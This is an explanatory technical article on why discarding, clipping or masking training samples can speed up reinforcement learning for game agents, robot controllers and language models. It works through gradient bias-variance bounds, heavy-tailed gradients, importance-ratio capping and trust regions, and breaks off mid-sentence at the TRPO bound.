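# When conservative data filtering speeds up reinforcement learning

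## What is filtered, and what counts as faster learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Today the policy is usually a neural network. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing agents and robot controllers, and to make large language models better at mathematics and programming.

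Collecting experience takes substantial resources, yet some training methods discard part of it. A conservative filter is any rule that drops experience, or cancels its effect on the policy, because learning from it would change behaviour too much or in an unwanted direction. One would expect filtering to slow learning, since the learner should need more experience to make up for what it ignores.

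In several other experiments, training that excluded more data was faster. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, compared their algorithm, GSPO, with another, GRPO, for training a language model. GSPO excluded about a hundred times as many tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) as GRPO, but still scored higher for the same computing power and number of questions. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, trained agents on six small games and control problems and removed the records that their method marked as harmful. Agents trained with this filtering needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds of training to match those trained without it.

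### The training loop

Training repeats the same cycle many times:

1. The current policy attempts a batch of tasks. Each recorded attempt is a rollout: an episode of a game, or one generated answer from a language model.
2. The algorithm estimates an advantage for each action, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation.
3. From the advantages it computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's weights.
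4. It takes a small step in that direction.
5. The changed policy goes out and collects the next batch.

Because of the last step, a bad update worsens both the policy and the next round of data, which that policy produces.

In the games that Hu and colleagues used, each round collects 2,048 records. Each record holds the situation, the action, the reward, the action's log-probability, a predicted value and an advantage estimate. The algorithm goes through the batch ten times, 64 records at a time, for 320 gradient steps per round. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in the same way, where the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far and the action is the next token. In a mathematics task, an automatic checker then rewards the finished answer.

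GRPO computes advantages by comparing several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight answers, and each of the two right ones gets a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

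The policy gradient turns these numbers into an update:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta g$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the policy's probability of taking action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the direction of weight change that raises the log-probability of that action fastest. $\hat{A}_i$ is the estimated advantage, $N$ is the number of samples, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

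The formula assumes on-policy data, generated by the very policy under training. Practice breaks that assumption quickly. Zheng and colleagues split each batch into four parts and update after each, so from the second part onward the answers come from a policy that no longer exists. Such data is off-policy. The usual correction multiplies each term by an importance ratio:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

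This ratio is the action's probability under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the data. If a token had probability 0.2 when the model wrote it and has probability 0.3 now, its ratio is 1.5. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in the field, also clips, which means it stops learning from a sample once the ratio has moved past a set limit in the direction that the advantage favours.

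GSPO drops more tokens than GRPO, but it also computes one importance ratio for a whole answer instead of one for every token, which makes its result harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to less noisy gradients. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives some reason to credit the clipping. Its experiments removed GSPO's reweighting but kept the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This evidence is preliminary, since it comes from one model and one dataset, and it doesn't explain why clipping whole answers should work better than clipping tokens.

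To compare whole policies rather than single actions, researchers use the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \, \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average of $\ln(P(x)/Q(x))$ over all outcomes $x$, weighted by their probability under $P$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If $P$ splits evenly between two answers and $Q$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. The order matters, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.37.

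The choice of comparison policy also matters. Many recipes penalise distance from a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that reward eventually crashed when a trillion-parameter model was trained without this penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, describes a different trend in 2026, in which the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 drop the penalty and instead cancel gradients from tokens on which the trained policy has drifted from the one that generated the data. A policy can move far from its starting point while staying close, at every step, to the policy that generated its latest batch.

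### Where a filter can act

Filtering tasks before the model attempts them saves the most compute, because it avoids both the rollout and the update, but the filter also has the least information to use. *Frontier Learning* (2026) takes this approach, directing training towards problems at the edge of what the model can do.

Filtering after the rollout can save compute only on the update, because the answers have already been generated. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, typically generate 64 answers to a question and train on 16 of them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, discard a question's whole group when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. All advantages in such a group are zero, so it takes up room in the batch without contributing any gradient. Neither rule is conservative in the strict sense. Xu and colleagues keep the answers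 with the highest and lowest rewards and drop the middle, which is mostly the part that would have moved the policy least. Their results are evidence that dropping data can help, but they don't show whether it helps to drop the data that would move the policy most.

Finer filters work on single tokens, usually by masking, which keeps a sample in the batch but sets its contribution to the gradient to zero. The last kind of filter uses gradients to choose which records to drop. Before the update, Hu and colleagues compare each record's gradient with the gradient of a stand-in for expected reward. This gives an influence score, an estimate of whether the record helps or harms, and they drop a share of the records with negative scores.

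### What a large behavioural shift can mean

"Experience that would change behaviour sharply" can refer to any of three properties, and a filter built for one can miss the others entirely.

One criterion is distance from the current policy. Suppose an older version of a model wrote a certain word with probability 0.5, and the current version would write it with probability 0.05. The importance ratio is then 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. *RollVerify* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures drift as the absolute gap between this ratio and 1, averaged over the tokens of an answer. For this word, the gap is 0.9. Drift describes where the data came from and does not show whether the word was a good choice.

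Another is the size of the gradient. If only one answer in the earlier group of eight is right, its advantage is 2.6, whereas if four are right, each has an advantage of exactly 1. Other things equal, the single right answer produces a gradient 2.6 times as large, even if the current policy has just written it and there is no drift.

The remaining property is direction, or whether a record pushes the agent towards the right behaviour. In FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a small grid to a goal without falling into holes, Hu and colleagues found that the records with the worst influence scores included steps away from the goal with positive advantages and steps towards it with negative ones. Training on these records teaches the agent to move away from the goal. In a language-model example, Yu and colleagues' setup penalised any answer that hit the length limit, even if its reasoning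 was sound. Masking the cut-off answers raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36.

A gradient's size and direction can easily vary independently. Suppose the change that would improve a policy with two weights is $(1, 0)$. A sample with gradient $(3, 1)$ is large and helpful, because its dot product with that change is 3. A sample with gradient $(-0.2, 0)$ is small and harmful, because its dot product is $-0.2$. The lone right answer is large and helpful, so a filter that dropped samples for their size alone would remove it first.

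Hu and colleagues tested giving more weight to records with a large TD error, which is the gap between a predicted value and the value implied by the reward and the next state. This is roughly the reverse of a conservative filter, since it favors surprising records. It sped up learning in FrozenLake almost as much as their own method did, but in LunarLander, a harder landing task, it made learning slower than ordinary training. The size of a record's TD error is therefore a poor guide to how much the record helps learning.

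Reinforcing a correct answer that the model already gives with high probability can do harm, even though the current policy produced the answer and the gradient is small because there is little probability left to add. *GRPODropout* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeatedly reinforcing such answers squeezes out alternative lines of reasoning. Its method dropped some of them, about 12 per cent of the rollouts that would otherwise have counted towards training, and the average score over ten benchmarks rose by 1.55 points. Most of that gain came from one of the three models, which improved by 2.8 points, while the other two improved by less than one point each.

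The gain also depended on Deng and colleagues recentring the remaining advantages. Removing only positive advantages leaves the rest with a negative average, which shifts the probability of unsampled answers, good or bad. Without recentring, the average score of their four-billion-parameter model fell to 16, compared with 63 with no filter.

Correct answers to easy questions are not always harmful. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) dropped correct answers to questions that the model got right at least half the time, until correct and wrong answers were equal in number. Accuracy fell from 0.345 to 0.332, and the filtering saved almost no time. Deng and colleagues instead picked out the answers that the model was already most likely to give. The effect seems to depend a good deal on which correct answers are removed.

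A filter based on distance from the current policy also needs to account for the direction of the update. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) uses a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the data-generating policy for its data to predict improvement reliably. It removes the gradient of a token outside that region only if the update would push the policy further out. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) masks whole answers on which the policy has drifted far, but only those with negative advantages. It claims only that this rule stabilized some training runs that were otherwise unstable.

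### Four meanings of "faster"

Sample efficiency is performance per unit of experience collected. Hu and colleagues measure it by counting rounds, since every round collects the same number of records. Sample efficiency matters most when experience is hard to collect, as with a physical robot.

Learning in fewer gradient steps doesn't always mean using fewer rollouts. Yu and colleagues reached 50 on AIME 2024 in half the steps that DeepSeek had needed to reach 47 from the same base model. But they discard groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keep sampling until the batch is full, so each step uses more rollouts. They report that total training time barely increased, because generation time depends mostly on the longest answers.

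Learning speed can also be measured in wall-clock time. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) presents a pruning method, FastRL, that completed 200 training steps in 8.8 hours, compared with 25.2 for GRPO. The best accuracy within those steps was about the same, so FastRL was much faster per hour but not per step. In other cases, filtering shortens each round and also reduces the number of rounds. When Hu and colleagues trained a language model to write less toxic text, filtering out about half the data cut a round from 88 seconds to 45. The model also needed fewer than half as many rounds, so the whole run took about a quarter of the time.

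The unfiltered run may also collapse and never reach a level that the filtered run reaches, in which case there is no speed ratio to compute. Zheng and colleagues found that collapse under GRPO is often irreversible, and that going back to an earlier checkpoint and carefully retuning the settings did not rescue training.

Yao and colleagues give the clearest example of these measures conflicting. To keep processors busy, they paused long answers and finished them after the policy had changed, so parts of the same answer came from different policies. They then tried discarding answers based on their age or measured drift.

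| Training run (Qwen3-4B, 500 steps) | AIME 2024 score | Cost in GPU days |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data only | 29.4 | 30.1 |
| Mixed data, no filter | 19.5 | 19.4 |
| Mixed data, strictest age limit | 21.2 | 26.6 |
| Mixed data, drift limit 0.02 | 21.1 | 27.1 |
| Mixed data, drift limit 0.01 | 27.7 | 29.0 |
| Mixed data, drift limit 0.005 | 29.9 | 33.3 |

For the same number of steps, the strictest drift limit scores ten points higher than no filter. It also uses the most compute of any run in the table, more even than training on fresh data, because generating the discarded answers takes compute. Age was a poor proxy for drift, as the age limits left much of the drift in place and recovered little of the lost accuracy. Yao and colleagues avoided discarding whole answers by cutting off only the drifted tail and having the current policy rewrite it. On a model twice the size, this nearly matched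 the accuracy of fresh data (57.2 against 57.3, averaged over four benchmarks) and took 57.5 GPU days instead of 98.1.

### Controls

The simplest control drops the same share of data at random. If random dropping helps too, the benefit does not come from the filter's choice of samples. In Hu and colleagues' test, random dropping did significantly worse than no filtering. Xu and colleagues compared four rules for picking answers, including random choice, and their own rule stayed ahead throughout training.

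A fair comparison also needs equal compute and an accurate count of the answers each run collected. In most of their single-processor tests, Xu and colleagues let the filtered run generate 64 answers per question and the unfiltered run only 16 or 8. The filtered run reached the unfiltered run's best accuracy in less time, but it had seen several times as many answers per question, so these tests hardly show that it learned more from less data. Their eight-processor tests are cleaner because both runs generated 512 answers per question, of which the filtered run trained on 128. Across all their settings, the speed-up in elapsed time was at least 1.7-fold.

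The easiest control to forget is an unfiltered run with a retuned learning rate. If four samples have gradients of 1, 1, 1 and −1 along some direction, their mean is 0.5. Dropping the last one raises the mean to 1, so the policy moves twice as far per step, just as it would if the learning rate were doubled. A comparison with random dropping cannot detect this effect, because random dropping leaves the mean unchanged on average.

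*Frontier Learning* checked for under-tuned baselines by trying six learning rates, from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, on two competing methods. Neither method exceeded about 35 per cent accuracy at any rate, well short of *Frontier Learning*'s own result, and training collapsed at the higher rates. The sweep used a single random seed, but it makes under-tuning an unlikely explanation for the gap. Zheng and colleagues tuned GRPO's clipping limits for their comparison, which partly addresses the same concern. Hu and colleagues list one learning rate per environment. They also tuned the share of harmful records to drop in each environment and reported the best result, which came from dropping half in FrozenLake and an eighth in LunarLander. Some of their 20 to 67 per cent gain may therefore come from tuning that was not done for the unfiltered runs.

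## Why dropping a few samples can allow a larger step

Gradient noise limits how large a learning rate a training run can use. A filter that removes much of this noise allows a larger learning rate, and the larger steps can more than make up for the useful gradient that the filter also removes.

### The bias and variance condition

Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected reward of a policy with weights $\theta$, and let $\nabla J$ be its gradient with respect to $\theta$. A training run can only estimate $\nabla J$ from a batch of samples. Over many batches from the same policy, the estimate $\hat g$ has a mean $m$ and a variance $v$, which is the average squared distance between $\hat g$ and $m$. With fresh data and no filter, $m$ equals $\nabla J$. A filter usually moves $m$ away from $\nabla J$, a shift called bias, but a good filter also lowers $v$.

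The calculation assumes that $J$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance the weights move. If $L$ is high, $J$ can curve sharply, and a gradient measured at one point soon goes out of date. Under this assumption, a step of size $\eta$ along $\hat g$ satisfies

$$J(\theta + \eta \hat g) \;\ge\; J(\theta) + \eta \, \nabla J \cdot \hat g - \frac{L}{2}\,\eta^2 |\hat g|^2$$

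The term with $\eta$ is the gain that the step would bring if the slope stayed constant. The term with $\eta^2$ is the most that curvature can take back. Averaged over batches, $\hat g$ becomes $m$ and $|\hat g|^2$ becomes $|m|^2 + v$, so

$$\text{expected gain} \;\ge\; \eta \, \nabla J \cdot m - \frac{L}{2}\,\eta^2 \left(|m|^2 + v\right)$$

The gain grows in proportion to the step size and the penalty in proportion to its square, so there is a best step size in between:

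$$\eta^* = \frac{\nabla J \cdot m}{L\,(|m|^2 + v)}, \qquad \text{guaranteed gain} = \frac{(\nabla J \cdot m)^2}{2L\,(|m|^2 + v)}$$

The product $\nabla J \cdot m$ measures how much of the average update points in the right direction. If it isn't positive, the bound doesn't guarantee improvement at any step size. In the denominator, $|m|^2$ is the curvature penalty from the average update, and $v$ is the penalty from random movement around it. The random movement produces no improvement on average, but it moves the weights just as far into regions where the gradient is out of date.

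Li and Liu (2025), in a series of blog posts on why language-model training collapses, use a bound of this kind to separate two failures. Bias pushes training towards the wrong solution, and variance stalls it. Training stalls because, in the formula for $\eta^*$, the best step size shrinks towards zero as $v$ grows.

The formula gives only a lower bound on the gain. $L$ is the worst curvature anywhere, and most steps encounter less, so a method with a smaller guaranteed gain can still do better in practice. Nobody knows $\nabla J$ or $L$ for a large network, so engineers look for a good step size by trial and error.

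### A worked example

Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and the unfiltered estimate is unbiased with variance 9. One filter keeps 80 per cent of the mean gradient, and another keeps 20 per cent. Both cut the variance to 1 without changing the mean's direction.

| Gradient estimate | Length of mean | Variance | Best step size | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.0 | 9 | 0.10/L | 0.050/L |
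| Filter that removes mostly noise | 0.8 | 1 | 0.49/L | 0.195/L |
| Filter that also removes most of the signal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.19/L | 0.019/L |

The 80 per cent filter discards a fifth of the useful gradient but almost quadruples the guaranteed progress per step, to $0.64 / (2L \times 1.64)$, or about 0.195/L. Most of the improvement comes from the step size, which is almost five times larger. At the old step size of 0.10/L, the same filter would guarantee only 0.072/L.

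The unfiltered run can't catch up by raising its learning rate, because no learning rate can improve its ratio of signal to noise. At a step size of 0.49/L, its guarantee falls to −0.70/L, so the step could make the policy much worse.

The 20 per cent filter also allows a step almost twice as large as no filter does, but the run learns less than half as fast, so being able to use a higher learning rate does not guarantee faster learning.

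A filter that shortens the mean to a fraction $c$ of its length without turning it helps when the remaining variance is below $c^2$ times the old variance. A filter that keeps 80 per cent of the mean must therefore remove more than 36 per cent of the variance. One that keeps 20 per cent must remove more than 96 per cent, so the filter in the table, which removed 89 per cent, falls short. For a given length and variance, turning the mean 45 degrees away from $\nabla J$ halves the guaranteed gain.

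The benefit also depends on batch size, because averaging over more samples lowers the variance too. Per step, the 80 per cent filter helps as much as making the batch 5.8 times larger. If both runs used batches a hundred times larger, the variance would be 0.09 without the filter and 0.01 with it, and the filter's advantage would shrink from almost fourfold to about 7 per cent. Filtering helps when the dropped tail contains much noise and little signal, and it helps most when batches are small and noisy.

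### Heavy-tailed gradients

A few samples can cause nearly all the noise. Suppose 99 of every 100 samples have a gradient of 1 along some direction, and the other has a gradient of +30 or −30 with equal probability. The variance per sample is about 9, almost all of it from the outliers. Setting the outliers to zero cuts the variance to about 0.01 and leaves the mean unchanged at 0.99. But if the outliers were rare successes that all pointed the same way, dropping them would also remove signal.

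A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to dominate its averages. *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2019) looked for such tails in supervised learning, where a network learns from fixed examples. The gradient noise in an image classifier stayed close to its typical size, but in the language model BERT some batches had far more noise than average, and the estimated variance had not settled even with nearly ten million samples.

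The theory by Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues covers noise so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite. With such noise, ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size can fail to converge. Even on the function $x^2/2$, the expected squared gradient is infinite after one step, however small the step. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold but keeps its direction, restores convergence. The clipped estimate is biased, but they proved that no algorithm can beat clipping's convergence rate by more than a constant factor.

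The rate depends on a number $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, where lower values mean heavier tails. After $K$ steps on a non-convex problem, the remaining gradient is of order

$$K^{-\frac{\alpha-1}{3\alpha-2}}$$

Halving the remaining gradient takes 16 times as many steps when the variance is finite ($\alpha = 2$) and 32 times as many when $\alpha = 1.5$. Heavy tails slow training even with the best treatment, but without clipping, training may not converge at all.

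Noise doesn't explain everything about these methods. The noise theory was meant to explain why Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight using past gradients, beats plain gradient descent on language models. *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023) describes a follow-up by Kunstner and colleagues in which Adam still did better when every step used the full dataset, which removes sampling noise.

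Clipping can also speed up training for a reason unrelated to outliers. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, a paper with the same first author, drop the assumption that one constant $L$ limits the curvature everywhere. They let the limit rise with the length of the gradient:

$$\|\nabla^2 f(x)\| \le L_0 + L_1 \|\nabla f(x)\|$$

Here $f$ is the loss to minimise and $\nabla^2 f$ is its matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. A fixed step size has to be small enough for the steepest region the run may cross, so it is smaller than necessary elsewhere. Clipping shortens the step only where the gradient is long. With $L_0 = L_1 = 1$ and a steepest gradient of length 100, the paper's convergence proof for a fixed step uses a size of 1/202, while its proof for clipping uses 1/10 wherever the gradient is short, about twenty times as large.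 This ratio grows without limit as the steepest gradient gets longer. Since nobody knows $L_0$ and $L_1$ in advance, *Adaptive Normalized Gradient Method for $(L_0,L_1)$-smooth Problems* (2026) estimates a region that contains them as the algorithm runs.

In Zhang, He and colleagues' experiments, a small language model used a learning rate of 30 with clipping and 2 without. An image classifier used 5 with clipping and 1 without. In both tasks, clipped training reduced the loss fastest. The theorem assumes bounded noise, so it does not cover heavy tails, and the method shortens whole updates instead of dropping samples. The work still supports the worked example's central point, that limiting a few extreme steps lets all the others be larger.

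### Where the tails come from in PPO

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, trained PPO on eight simulated robot-control tasks and found that its gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on. They measured this using kurtosis, a statistic that rises when extreme values dominate.

On the first gradient step after each round of data collection, when the data is still on-policy, the heavy tail in the gradients came from the advantages. Dividing each gradient by its advantage removed it. The outliers were mostly negative advantages, which Garg and colleagues attribute to the value network overestimating the states where those actions were taken. Many of the largest updates that make an action less likely may therefore be due more to the value network's error than to the action itself.

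On later steps, as the policy moved away from the one that generated the data, the importance ratios added a second source of outliers. Robot-control policies often draw their actions from a normal distribution, and for these the mathematics is simple. Let $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ be the standard deviation of the policy that collected the data and $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ that of the current policy, with the same mean. If the new policy is wider, the importance ratio has a heavy tail with index

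$$\alpha^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 - \sigma_{\text{old}}^2}$$

and its variance is finite only if $\alpha^*$ exceeds 2. A policy 10 per cent wider has an index of 5.8, which is harmless by this test. At 50 per cent wider the index is 1.8, and the variance is infinite. The outliers are actions that the old policy rarely took and the new one takes much more often.

PPO's clipping is a filter because it acts on individual samples, unlike gradient clipping. Garg and colleagues added PPO's clipping rules one at a time to an unclipped version and found that the rules removed much of the tail caused by off-policy data. When they ran the unclipped version for 20 and 30 passes over each batch instead of 10, the ratios grew more heavy-tailed, rewards fell and training became unstable, even though the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed within its usual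 range. The average distance between two policies can evidently look safe while a few samples dominate the update.

One study tested whether PPO's clipping works mainly by controlling outliers, by replacing it with another method of limiting their influence. The method split each batch into blocks, averaged the gradient within each block, and took the geometric median of the block averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme samples can distort one block's average without moving the median much. On seven of the eight tasks, this method clearly beat unclipped PPO and came close to standard PPO, but did not surpass it. Outlier control is therefore a plausible explanation for most of the benefit of clipping, at least in these tasks.

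PPO's clipping does not limit extreme advantages. When Garg and colleagues capped the negative ones, performance improved on five of the eight tasks. The experiment shows that these outliers can do harm, but it offers less guidance on how to set a cap in advance, because the researchers tuned the cap separately for each task.

### SAUNA, an early filter for noisy samples

Flet-Berliac and Preux (2019), in *Only Relevant Information Matters*, had already tried dropping noisy samples from PPO's updates. Their method, SAUNA, scores how well the value network predicts the rewards that follow:

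$$\mathcal{V}^{ex} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (R_t - V(s_t))^2}{\sum_t (R_t - \bar R)^2}$$

$R_t$ is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards, $V(s_t)$ is the predicted value, and $\bar R$ is the average of the $R_t$. A score of 1 means perfect prediction. A score of 0 means the network does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score means it does worse.

An extra output of the network learns to predict this score for each situation. SAUNA rejects a record when the absolute value of its predicted score is less than 0.3 times the median so far, and keeps collecting until the batch is full. This rule keeps records from situations that the value network predicts well or very badly, and rejects those in between. SAUNA is not a conservative filter, because it keeps surprising experience by design. It is relevant to the condition above as a test of whether removing uninformative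 records speeds up learning.

Averaged over six random seeds, SAUNA beat PPO on all six simulated robot tasks. It rejected 5 to 10 per cent of records early in training and 2 to 6 per cent near the end. Two controls suggest that the filter itself caused the improvement. Training the extra output without rejecting any records did not give the same benefit, and rejecting the same number of records at random did worse than plain PPO.

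The gains were not consistent. On a harder robot task, SAUNA learned faster than PPO with a small network but not with a larger one. On Atari video games, it brought no overall improvement. Flet-Berliac and Preux also tuned SAUNA's two settings but left PPO's at their published values.

The SAUNA paper reports larger gradients with the filter on and attributes them to noise no longer diluting the useful signal. But larger gradients also produce larger steps, which a higher learning rate might have achieved without a filter. The size of the noise effect is also uncertain. If 8 per cent of the samples carried no signal and only ordinary noise, removing them would help about as much as collecting 9 per cent more data. For a much bigger benefit, the rejected samples would have to be unusually noisy, or the filter would have to help in some other way. One possibility is that it helps agents avoid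 or escape bad habits. In the HalfCheetah task, PPO agents often settle into sliding along on their backs, which agents trained with SAUNA could avoid or stop doing.

### Dropping, capping or slowing down

An engineer who finds a sample with an extreme importance ratio can drop it, cap its ratio, or lower the learning rate for all samples. The choice is especially important for language models, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios of its tokens. Li and Liu show that the gradient estimate has no bias with full, uncapped ratios. However, its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. If each token multiplied the bound on the variance by 1.01, a thousand tokens would multiply it by about 21,000.

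Effective sample size shows how much damage one ratio can do. It estimates how many equally weighted samples would give the same amount of noise:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}$$

Suppose a batch has 64 answers, of which 63 have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 50. The effective sample size is about 5. Capping the large ratio at 8 raises the effective sample size to about 40, and dropping that answer raises it to 63.

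Dropping removes the most noise but can also introduce the most bias, since a dropped answer no longer counts at all. Capping keeps the answer's direction and part of its weight. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), part of the documentation for the verl training library, recommends capping when the data is clean and the mismatch moderate, and dropping when the mismatch is severe or the extreme samples are likely to be garbage. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refines capping by calibrating the cap to the mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. It proves an upper bound on the noise, but the method introduces a bias that depends on how much weight the cap removes.

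Lowering the learning rate scales every sample equally, so it adds no bias but also can't improve the signal-to-noise ratio. In the worked example, the unfiltered run achieves 0.05/L at its best learning rate. A lower learning rate can fix a run whose steps are too large, but it can't match a filter that removes mostly noise.

Dropping samples can also bias training toward short answers. Li gives the example of tokens with an average ratio of 1.1. A 10-token answer then has a total ratio of 2.6, while a 100-token answer has one of about 13,780. A fixed limit on the total drops the long answer even though its tokens have drifted no further, so the model learns mostly from short answers. Taking the geometric mean of the token ratios removes this bias, because both answers then score 1.1.

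Another bias arises because DAPO masks cut-off answers after computing the group's advantages, as the blogger kalomaze points out in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*. The masked answers still affect the average to which the others are compared. In the earlier group of two right answers and six wrong ones, masking three of the wrong answers leaves the other five with an average advantage of +0.35 instead of zero, so the update favours them. DAPO's masking still raised its test scores, so this bias need not outweigh the benefit.

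In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared all three treatments in asynchronous training, where one set of processors generates answers while another updates the policy, so the data is always somewhat old. In unstable runs, the effective sample size collapsed first. Then the KL divergence between the two policies rose sharply, and accuracy fell.

When a small model learned school mathematics from data up to 12 updates old, dropping whole answers above a fixed ratio failed at both limits tested, 2 and 8, because it masked nearly every answer. Capping the ratio of the whole answer at 8 held off collapse longer than any other capping or dropping rule, but did not reliably prevent it. These runs were a deliberately hard test because they used processors known for large numerical mismatches. On a separate task with a larger model, cutting the learning rate to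 a tenth made capped training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) is more favourable to smaller updates, reporting that they suppress the mismatch between generation and training. It proposes a learning-rate schedule as the remedy and warns that masking and clipping can themselves cause collapse in long runs. In a post on the same work, Zhang, Li and colleagues treat a rising gradient norm as a warning sign. Because the signal in the gradient usually shrinks as a model learns its training data, they infer that the growth is noise. A schedule can keep the learning rate high while gradients are still informative, which may explain why it does better than the constant low rate that Huang and colleagues tested.

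Huang and colleagues' own method lowers the learning rate only for unreliable batches. It divides the effective share of the batch by the effective share in on-policy training, then multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the result. In the batch of 64 with one ratio of 50, the rate would fall to about 28 per cent of normal. The method also caps ratios at 8 and subtracts a variance-minimising baseline from the rewards. In tests that removed one part at a time, both the variable rate and the baseline helped.

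On a long mathematics task with tool use, this method reached 27.8 per cent on AIME 2025 in 169 GPU hours, while training that waited for fresh data reached 26.7 per cent in 420 GPU hours. On a set of shorter mathematics problems, the method scored 71.6 per cent in 93 GPU hours, and training that waited scored 72.0 per cent in 134. Most of the saving in GPU hours comes from not waiting for fresh answers. Controlling the variance made the older answers usable, since training with capping alone collapsed on the long task.

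## Trust regions and the masking of answers the policy would not give

Besides noise, one reason to limit how far a single update can move a policy is that each batch covers only the situations the old policy reached. The updated policy may reach others, so an update can look good on the data and still make the policy worse, however many samples the batch contains.

Suppose an agent starts at a fork. The left path gives a reward of 0.5. The right path leads to a room with two doors, where one gives 1 and the other gives 0. The current policy goes right 1 per cent of the time and then picks the good door 90 per cent of the time, so its expected reward is 0.504. An update then raises the probability of going right to 0.9, which makes sense because the average reward on that path has been 0.9. But the update also lowers the probability of picking the good door to 0.1, perhaps because the network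 uses the same weights for the room and for some other situation.

The old policy reaches the room in only one attempt in a hundred, so the mistake there barely affects the reward predicted from its data, and the predicted reward rises to 0.852. The actual reward falls to 0.14, because the new policy enters the room nine times out of ten and usually picks the wrong door. A tenth of the same update would have helped. If the agent followed the new policy in only one decision in ten, the predicted reward would be 0.539 and the actual reward 0.532.

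### How far a policy can safely move

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm around this problem and called it conservative policy iteration. Earlier methods estimated the value of every action and then switched outright to the actions that looked best. After such a switch, performance can fall by up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in the value estimates. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss can reach 198 times the error. Conservative policy iteration instead mixes a small share $\alpha$ of the improved policy $\pi'$ into the old policy $\pi$:

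$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s)$$

For this mixture, Kakade and Langford proved that the expected reward $\eta$ satisfies

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

The policy advantage $\mathbb{A}$ is the average advantage of the actions $\pi'$ chooses, measured in the states the old policy visits. $\varepsilon$ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that $\pi'$ has in any single state. For small $\alpha$, the gain grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the penalty in proportion to $\alpha^2$. Harm requires the agent to depart from the old policy twice, once to reach an unfamiliar state and again to act badly there, and both departures become rarer as $\alpha$ shrinks.

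The formula also gives a safe step size. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and values are scaled to the same range, then $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ guarantees a gain of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and a policy advantage of 0.1, the agent would follow the improved policy in one decision out of 4,000, for a guaranteed gain of at least 0.00125. Steps this small would make learning extremely slow.

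Neural networks don't mix policies this way, so Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any pair of policies. Their bound, which underlies the TRPO algorithm, is

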